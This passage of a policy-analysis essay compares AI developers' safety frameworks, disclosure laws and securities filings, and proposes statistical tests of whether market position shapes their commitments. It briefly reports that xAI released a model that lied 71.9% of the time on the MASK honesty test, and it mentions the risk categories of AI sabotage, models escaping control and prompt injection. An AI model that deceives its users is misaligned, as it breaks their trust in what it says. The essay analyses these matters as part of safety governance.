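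A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing, protection of model weights and risks from using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must summarise its catastrophic-risk tests by the time it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

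Developers can put the release information in a model card, so publishing the card late for a covered model may now break the law. In 2025, when Google was late to publish its Gemini 2.5 card, it broke only a public promise.

The European AI Act sets its threshold by computing power instead of revenue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts that threshold at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Developers above it must test their models against attack and report incidents, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

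The European duties began in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to the Act, so the list of signatories shows which companies chose this way to comply, not which have legal duties. A signatory such as Mistral could also have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

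Anthropic also names New York's RAISE Act among the measures that require safety frameworks. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public services could influence opinion to submit a security assessment to officials and register their algorithms with them. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

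### How a threshold creates a link with size

Suppose there are ten developers, five above a revenue threshold and five below it, and two in each group publish a framework voluntarily. A law then requires the five large developers to publish one. All five now have a framework, compared with two of the small developers, so the correlation between size and publication rises from 0 to 0.65 even though no company's competitive motives have changed.

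The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks in 2026 as American and European deadlines approached. Regulation may have prompted these changes. All five companies are far above California's revenue threshold, with SpaceX's revenue counted towards xAI's total.

Size-based duties cannot explain why frameworks first appeared. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, when its annual revenue was $41 million, less than a tenth of the threshold California later set in SB 53. All twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 also came out before the law took effect, including those from small companies such as Magic. California's legislature noted in the law that the major developers already treated frameworks as best practice but reported inconsistently.

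The thresholds are also not entirely independent of the companies they cover. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) again favored thresholds based on revenue and spending. Such thresholds have a good public rationale, since a small company may struggle with the paperwork and is less likely to have a dangerous model. But a large developer also loses little by supporting a duty it already meets. If leading firms influence where the thresholds are set, part of the law's effect comes indirectly from market position.

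### Fines for breaking one's own framework

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. This gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. A company that promises to repeat its tests every three months breaks its promise if it takes four, but it could hardly break a promise that it may repeat them "as appropriate".

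Under the law, a false or misleading statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. There is no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a company could be fined for an honest mistake in carrying out a strict promise. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear, and that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify.

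xAI has already shown how a precise promise can embarrass a company. According to the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Few people could have caught a company that had promised only "adequate honesty".

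The fine is too small to worry the leading developers much. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million about every 13 minutes. A company that sustained that rate for a year would face a maximum European fine of $1.2 billion. Amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Publicity and lawsuits probably give a large company stronger reasons to be careful than the fine does.

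A fixed fine hurts a smaller company more. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, but 0.0025% for one with revenue of $40 billion. If the risk of a fine makes companies write vaguer commitments, the smallest covered developers should write the vaguest ones. The largest firms would then appear to make the firmest commitments, partly because they can most easily afford the fine for breaking them.

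SB 53 also pushes in the other direction, since a framework must cover all ten subjects to comply. But the law mostly requires developers to describe their approach to each subject, without setting how strict that approach must be. Frameworks will therefore probably cover more subjects without necessarily promising more about each. Scores could rise on ratings that give credit for mentioning a subject and fall on ratings that reward firm promises. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

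Breaking a disclosure law may sometimes be cheaper for a company than obeying it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues this about another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, while disclosure could help copyright holders sue. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals 600,000 maximum penalties. A developer with a lot to lose in court might therefore disclose less than a small developer under the same law.

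### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic offers the clearest evidence that the intended reader affects the text, because it has separate frameworks for different purposes. On 19 December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which made it the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Two months later it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Anthropic's market position changed little in those two months, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between the documents.

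The table draws on Anthropic's description of the compliance framework, version 3.0 of the Anthropic policy, and the commentary by Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements | To set out what Anthropic considers best practice |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
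| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Included | Included |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Not in Anthropic's list of the risks covered | Included |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | Set by SB 53: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
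| Recommendations for other developers | Not a legal requirement | A central part of the policy |

Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows SB 53. It lists the same risks as the statute's definition of catastrophic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. Neither names faster AI research as a separate danger. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, Anthropic explicitly declines to adopt any legal definition of catastrophic risk. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on its main priorities and will meet other legal requirements in separate documents.

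This helps explain why radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a change that competition explains poorly. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could also drop them from the policy more easily because the compliance framework still covered them. A researcher who read only the voluntary policy would therefore mistake a commitment that had moved for one that had been withdrawn.

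SB 53 protected disclosure but not Anthropic's promise to pause, the most demanding promise the company had disclosed. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensured companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. But the law requires a framework, not a promise to pause, and Anthropic dropped its promise two months later.

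SB 53 bans frontier developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and the ban covers voluntary policies too. It is less clear whether the Attorney General could also fine Anthropic for breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic has named a different document as its compliance framework. A company that separates the two can make ambitious statements in its voluntary policy and put the promises it might be fined for breaking in its compliance framework.

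Some of Anthropic's new voluntary commitments also resemble legal duties. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the regular reports that California and the European code require. Anthropic voluntarily goes further by publishing its reports, with some redactions, and explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. California keeps the summaries it receives confidential.

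The two audiences overlap somewhat, since Anthropic also cites the compliance framework on its voluntary commitments page, beside the pledge it made in Seoul. OpenAI divides its documents similarly. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation, while its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion.

### What investors need to know

Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell investors about their most significant risks every year. American companies do this in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual report, Form 10-K. They must include a risk if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. A danger to the public counts only if it could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

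False or incomplete filings can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or even criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). The SEC has fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI, and shareholders have sued others for failing to warn them about its risks.

American law gives companies a further reason to list many dangers. A public company whose forecast proves wrong has some protection from investors' lawsuits if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the forecast. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had particular reason to be thorough in its prospectus of November 2026. A long list of warnings may therefore reflect careful lawyers rather than unusual care with the company's models.

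Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section describing their business. Most of these companies are presumably not AI developers, so a developer's warning about AI is weak evidence of its position among developers.

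The researchers also read 444 statements about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. Many statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

A company can write more about AI without giving more information about what it does. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) studied 33,064 filings from companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2017 and 2025. It used a language model to find passages stating that a company was using AI for a particular purpose, and corrected the model's errors with 1,000 annotated passages. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, while those describing such use became 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from about 26% to 13%.

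Most of the growth in mentions of AI was in general or uncertain statements, not in plans or trials. Karasan points out that such statements can still describe a real risk or an investment. But counting mentions of AI would greatly overstate how much more companies had revealed about using it.

### Which harms appear in filings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. The study used 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders who checked samples mostly agreed with the models.

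The researchers had filings from both before and after each of 1,901 incidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 45% of these cases. They disclosed it neither before nor after in half of the cases. This figure depends on how broadly one defines a type of risk, but companies would still have missed 26% of incidents even if a warning about any AI harm counted.

Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who was harmed. Their filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or to the information people rely on. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.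 Alphabet had not warned investors about that type of risk and did not add it to its next filing.

Incidents rarely led companies to add new warnings. Of the 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk the company had not already disclosed, only 99 (about 9%) led to disclosure by its next regular filing. According to legitimacy theory, companies disclose more after bad publicity, but these filings offer little support for that claim. The theory may still hold for safety pages, which companies can use to reassure the public without admitting a risk to investors.

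Meta's annual report and its safety framework emphasize different dangers. Allmendinger and colleagues quote a warning in the January 2026 annual report about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. The safety framework concentrates on catastrophes that Meta's models would uniquely enable. A steady series of ordinary security failures could cost an investor money, while a reader worried about biological weapons would learn little from the annual report. Someone who read only one of the documents would get a misleading idea of which dangers Meta acknowledges.

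Stock market listing also complicates comparisons between companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have filed annual reports for years, while Anthropic went public only in November 2026 and OpenAI is still private. If a researcher counted securities filings as safety disclosures, the older, very valuable companies would seem more open than the two leading start-ups simply because the law had required more of them for longer.

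Mandatory disclosure can also make warnings less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies which warned of cyberattacks were more likely to suffer one later. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. Safety frameworks could likewise become less informative if every developer adopts similar legal language.

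### Correcting a comparison for the audience

Researchers can start by comparing each promise in a framework with the ten subjects in SB 53 and the requirements of the European code to identify which promises are required and which are voluntary. They would then analyse the two groups separately. Anthropic's danger thresholds would count as required, and its promise to match a rival's better safeguards as voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's index would need a similar adjustment, because signing the European code is one of its information-sharing indicators.

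METR (2025) published an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European code's safety and security chapter. If several companies use sentences similar to those in the example, the wording probably reflects the law or the template more than their market positions. Removing those sentences would leave the parts where companies made more of their own choices.

Comparing documents within each company removes more of the problem. Suppose a market leader scores 60 for its compliance framework and 50 for its voluntary one, while a weaker rival scores 55 and 20. The leader's voluntary score is 10 points below its compliance score, and the rival's is 35 points below. Both companies are subject to the same laws, so the 25-point difference between these gaps is better evidence that market position affects commitments than the raw scores are. But companies can move subjects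 from one document to the other, as Anthropic did with nuclear risks, so researchers should also score the two documents together.

Older texts are less influenced by the law, but choosing a cutoff date is difficult. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and the European AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Companies could anticipate these duties and may have written their frameworks with them in mind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks of 2023 are safer evidence of voluntary choices, but relying on texts that old leaves fewer companies to compare, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not publish theirs until 2025.

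The most convincing test would compare developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, but there are too few developers for it to work well. Their market positions would be almost the same but their legal duties would differ, so a jump in disclosure at the threshold would be an effect of the law. With two developers on each side, a perfect split, in which both of the larger ones publish and neither of the smaller ones does, would happen by chance one time in six. Even with three on each side, it would happen one time in 20.

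The computing threshold reduces the number of companies further, because a large frontier developer has to pass both thresholds. IBM's revenue is far above $500 million, but its Granite 3 8B model, which cost an estimated $10 million, is almost certainly too small to count, so IBM cannot serve as an example of a company that the framework duty covers. Most of the best-known developers are so far above the revenue threshold that their behavior cannot show what happens near it.

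Researchers could more practically follow one growing company across the threshold. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that already trains frontier models and first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the additional duties on 1 January 2027. Its market position will hardly change on that date, so researchers could compare what it published before and after with what a similar company below the threshold published. The main weakness is that a fast-growing company knows it will soon cross the threshold and may start writing for the regulator months earlier.

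## A homology test on AI developers

No published study appears to have tested AI developers for homology, the match between positions and position-takings that Bourdieu looked for among French publishers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) coded OpenAI's public writing over time and found that it focused mainly on safety and risk and used little of the vocabulary of academic ethics. But a study of one company cannot show whether companies in different positions write differently. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes a study of 112 AI ethics documents from 25 countries. That study compared companies with governments and NGOs but did not sort the companies by market position.

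A full test needs one table of the developers' positions, a separate table of their promises and a measure of how well the two match. The published ratings allow some rougher tests, but these mostly measure how much developers promise, not what kind of promises they make.

### Choosing the firms

Firms have to be chosen without regard to safety. SaferAI's sample doesn't meet this condition, because all twelve firms had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six other firms that had promised a framework but not published one, including the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

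A better rule would include every company that trains its own general-purpose models and had one on a public leaderboard on a fixed date. The date would also determine which version of each document is compared. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 lacked, so the choice of version would change xAI's place among the others.

Firms that publish no framework are coded "absent" for every clause, so they all fall on the same point of the map, and the map's main axis may only separate them from the firms that do publish. The researcher should therefore run the test twice, first on whether each firm publishes a framework and then, among the publishers, on what the frameworks contain.

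### Recording positions and promises

In *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (republished 2016), Bourdieu builds the space of positions from "active properties", those that give participants power over one another. The table below lists six plausible candidates for these properties among AI developers, along with home country.

| Measure | How to record it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
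| Capability | Place of the firm's best model on a public leaderboard | Changes with every release |
| AI revenue | Bands, such as under $500 million a year | Many firms do not report it separately |
| Corporate value | Bands | Includes unrelated businesses, such as SpaceX's rockets |
| Age | Years since the firm's first general-purpose model | The parent company may be much older |
| Funding | Main source: parent company, private investors, public shares or a state | Some firms have several |
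| Research standing | Citations of the firm's papers by outsiders | Skilled but secretive firms publish little |
| Country | Recorded, but left off the map | Reflects law and language as well as resources |

The map excludes country because its effect could be mistaken for an effect of market position. American firms might resemble one another in both tables because they share investors and laws.

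The researcher would record what each clause of the promises says without grading it. SaferAI gave G42, Anthropic and Google DeepMind different scores on external audits. A homology study would instead record that G42 promises an annual outside audit of compliance, Anthropic promises an outside review of procedures only, and Google DeepMind says outsiders might be involved. It would do the same for other topics, such as pauses, competitor clauses, board oversight and each type of risk. Using SaferAI's published quotations would save much of the work.

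The ethics study offers a simpler method. Pairs of coders read more than 4,000 pages and marked each of 25 topics as absent, minor or major in each document. This works well for identifying what organisations write about, but it can mislead in a study of promises. For example, Cohere discusses radiological and nuclear risks to explain why it leaves them out, and a coder who only marked topics would record them as present.

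### Comparing the two maps

Multiple correspondence analysis can turn each table into a map. Most earlier studies built only one map, usually of lifestyles, and then placed people's social characteristics on it. In *Testing the universalism of Bourdieu's homology*, Gayo, Joye and Lemel (2018) object that this treats lifestyles and social characteristics unequally, and that researchers have relied too much on comparing maps by eye. In *Class, Lifestyles and Politics*, a study of Norway, Flemmen, Jarness and Rosenlund (2019) built separate maps of social position, taste and political views and found that their structures were very similar. They argue that a real test of homology compares whole, independently built maps rather than single variables from each.

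Canonical correlation analysis, the method Gayo and colleagues used, would not suit AI developers. It finds the weighted sum of the position measures and the weighted sum of the practices that correlate most strongly with each other. Gayo and colleagues had data on more than 37,000 people in 26 countries. Seven measures of position and five clauses, applied to only twelve firms, would produce a perfect correlation even from random numbers.

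The Mantel test works better with small samples. It measures the distance between every pair of firms in each table, then calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. In an invented example, four developers are labelled A to D in order of size. A makes seven promises, B makes five of those seven, C makes two of B's five, and D makes none.

| Pair | Distance in position | Promises on which the two firms differ |
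|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 5 |
| A and D | 5 | 7 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |
| B and D | 4 | 5 |
| C and D | 1 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because the six pairs are not independent. Moving A, for example, would change three of them. The Mantel test shuffles the firms' names in one table and recalculates the correlation. Of the 24 possible orders, only the true order and its reverse, which mirrors the distances in the table of promises, give a correlation of 0.96 or more. The probability of a match this good by chance is therefore 2/24, or 8%. Four firms are too few for even this nearly perfect match to pass the usual 5% threshold.

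The Procrustes test compares the maps themselves. *Much beyond Mantel* (Lisboa, Peres-Neto and colleagues, 2014) explains the steps to soil and plant scientists. The analyst keeps one map fixed, then shifts, flips and rotates the other to minimize the sum of the squared distances between each firm's two points. The remaining sum measures the mismatch. The analyst then shuffles the firms' names on one map and repeats the fit to see how often chance would produce one as good. Twelve firms have about 479 million possible orders, so a computer would try a random sample of several thousand.

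In simulations reported in *How well do multivariate data sets match?* (Peres-Neto and Jackson, 2001), the Procrustes test detected real matches at least as well as the Mantel test. It also gives a separate distance for each firm, which would identify any developer whose promises do not fit its position, a mismatch like that of Éditions de Minuit among publishers. The Mantel test is better when the original data are distances, such as measurements of how similar the frameworks' wording is. Lisboa and colleagues recommend repeating a Procrustes analysis with different numbers of axes to see whether the result is consistent.

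However, rotation could align the main division among positions with a minor division among promises and still produce a good fit. Gayo and colleagues count a result as homology in the strict sense only if the first axes of the two maps are strongly linked, whether or not the second axes are too. The researcher should therefore correlate the first axes before rotating either map.

The researcher then repeats the test with country and audience held fixed. To hold country fixed, the computer shuffles names only among firms from the same country, so a difference between American and Chinese developers can no longer produce a match. To hold audience fixed, the researcher compares only the clauses that no law requires. A match that remains under both controls is much better evidence of homology than the first result.

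### What would refute homology

A study would clearly refute homology if it were large enough to detect a match and the table of promises still fit the table of positions no better than most random shuffles do. Researchers can check whether a study is large enough by simulating many tables of the same size, each with a match of known strength built in, and running the test on them. If the test finds the match in at least 80% of the simulated tables but finds none in the real ones, homology of that strength is wrong. Twelve firms would probably be too few to rule out anything but a very close match.

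It would also count against homology if the match between market positions and commitments disappeared among firms in the same country with the same audience, because law would then explain the match better than position. It would not count against homology if strong firms promised no more than weak ones, since firms can make the same number of promises but promise different things.

Researchers should choose the firms, the clauses and the threshold before they look at the results. With a few dozen clauses and seven measures of position, some combination will look impressive by chance.

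### Capability, corporate value and SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's scores allow a simple shuffling test. The five most capable developers score about ten points higher on average than the other seven. When the twelve scores are ranked from highest to lowest, with tied firms sharing a rank, these five rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8.5, which adds up to 20.5. For five firms picked at random, the ranks would add up to 32.5 on average.

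There are 792 ways to pick five firms from twelve, and 20 of them have a rank sum of 20.5 or less, so the probability of getting a rank sum this low by chance is 2.5%. That figure assumes the researcher predicted in advance that capable firms would score higher. Without that prediction, it doubles to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on which firms are in the test, as these calculations from the same scores show.

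| Firms included | Most capable developers among them | Picks at least as favorable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 5 | 20 of 792 | 2.5% |
| Without G42 | 5 | 5 of 462 | 1.1% |
| American firms only | 5 | 5 of 126 | 4.0% |
| Without Anthropic | 4 | 18 of 330 | 5.5% |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 | 16 of 120 | 13.3% |

The link remains among the nine American firms, so it is not just a difference between American and foreign ones. Leaving out G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, strengthens it. But the link weakens without Anthropic and weakens further without OpenAI, so Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI add little evidence of a general rule.

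The pattern disappears when the firms are grouped by corporate value. The five most valuable are Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Google, if SpaceX's full value is not counted as xAI's. They average 18.6%, slightly below the 19.4% of the other seven, and their rank sum is 30.5, close to what would be expected for five firms picked at random.

### Rank correlation in the AI Safety Index

For the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the natural test is Spearman's rank correlation between their safety scores and their models' capability. Each company gets a rank on both lists. The difference between its ranks is d, and the correlation for nine companies is

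ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/120.

The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. It needs to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so the squared differences in rank can add up to at most 36.

The Future of Life Institute selected companies partly from the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026, which it archived, but its results table omits their leaderboard ranks, so the actual correlation still has to be calculated from the archive. A hypothetical example using xAI, which ranked seventh on safety but which SaferAI's researchers counted among the most capable developers, can show how much the two rankings could differ and still pass the test. Suppose that xAI's models ranked second and that the other eight companies were in the same order on both lists. xAI's difference of 5 would add 25 to the sum of squared differences. OpenAI,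 Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba would each move down one place, adding 1 each. The sum would be 30 and the correlation 1 − 30/120 = 0.75, which passes.

| Companies | Formula | Needed for significance at 5% | Result if xAI ranked second in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1 − (sum of d²)/120 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Without Anthropic | 1 − (sum of d²)/84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| American firms only | 1 − (sum of d²)/20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

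*The last column is an illustration, not a measurement of the companies' capability.*

In this example, removing Anthropic makes a significant result insignificant. The five American companies could pass the test only if the two orders were identical, because five items have just 120 possible orders. *Tracing Human Diversity in South America's Southern Cone* faced the same limit when comparing skulls, genes and languages.

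Country is a serious confounder for any correlation across all nine companies. The American companies hold places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 in the index. Five companies picked at random from the nine would place at least as high on average only 3.2% of the time (four of 126 combinations). If American models also lead on capability, the test cannot separate the effect of capability from that of country.

We can already calculate a rank correlation between safety and corporate value for the five American companies. From most to least valuable in late November 2026, they were Google, xAI (counted as SpaceX), Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The squared differences from their safety ranks add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 32/20 = −0.6. The more valuable companies tended to score lower on safety, but five companies are far too few for this to be significant, and Anthropic's rise in value in early December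 would alone change the correlation to −0.3.

### From how much to what kind

Homology concerns which kinds of promise go with which kinds of capital. None of these calculations tests it, because they use total scores, which measure only how much a company promises. Two developers could both score 20%, one for its board oversight and the other for its lists of dangers, and their totals would not show the difference.

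SaferAI's ratings on four dimensions address that question slightly more directly. The five most capable developers all score higher than the other seven on both risk identification and risk analysis. On each dimension, five developers picked at random from the twelve would have a 1 in 792 chance of doing so. On governance, the top five's rank sum is 31, almost exactly what would be expected by chance.

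Subtracting each firm's governance score from its risk identification score gives a rough measure of emphasis that does not depend on its total.

| Developer | Risk identification minus governance, in points |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | +10 |
| Meta | +8 |
| xAI | +6 |
| Magic | +2 |
| Cohere | 0 |
| OpenAI | −3 |
| Nvidia | −9 |
| Amazon | −10 |
| Naver | −11 |
| Microsoft | −18 |
| G42 | −21 |
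| Anthropic | −23 |

The most capable developers lean slightly towards risk identification, but 80 of the 792 possible groups of the same size, or 10%, would lean at least as far. The most capable developers also differ from one another in emphasis. Google DeepMind and Meta, which both belong to large advertising businesses, have almost the same emphasis, as homology would predict. But Anthropic's emphasis is closest to those of G42 and Microsoft, and the three have very different resources. OpenAI's position is the most like Anthropic's, yet their emphases are 20 points apart.

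This is weak evidence against homology. The measure covers only two of the four dimensions, and a firm with low scores on both, such as Cohere, cannot have a large difference between them. It also still relies on grades, so Anthropic and Microsoft could get similar numbers from quite different clauses, which only a clause-by-clause comparison would reveal.

### Safety reputation as capital

The table of positions leaves out a reputation for safety, a resource that may matter a great deal to AI developers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If a reputation for safety attracts researchers and makes officials more cooperative, it gives a developer power in the field. It would then be symbolic capital by Bourdieu's definition, and the table would be incomplete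 without it.

Including reputation in the table of positions could make the test circular, however. Suppose four developers have the same revenue, capability and age. Two of them publish strict frameworks for reasons unrelated to their positions, and admirers start to think of those two as the safe ones. If the researcher then includes reputation, the tables of positions and commitments will divide the firms into the same two pairs, even though position had no influence on what any of them wrote.

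This mistake is easy to make with the ratings in this field. A researcher might use the AI Safety Index to measure reputation, but one of its six domains grades companies' frameworks, so a single clause in a framework could raise a company's entry in both tables. Surveys would not fully solve this problem, because people who call a company responsible may be thinking of its published promises.

One remedy is to measure each developer's reputation before the first framework appeared in September 2023, because a framework could not have caused a reputation that came before it. A researcher could count how many of each developer's staff had published research on AI safety by then, or how often outside specialists had cited that work. This would not cover firms founded later, and it would not rule out that the founders' convictions explain both the early hiring and the later framework.

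Leaving reputation out altogether is safer, but the researcher could then mistake an effect of reputation for a failure of homology. Anthropic, for example, would appear on the map next to firms with similar revenue and capability, but its promises might differ from theirs because it had a reputation to protect. The most informative approach is to run the comparison with and without the earlier measure of reputation and publish both results. If the match appeared only when the researcher used current reputation, it could just mean that companies with strict frameworks are known for having them.
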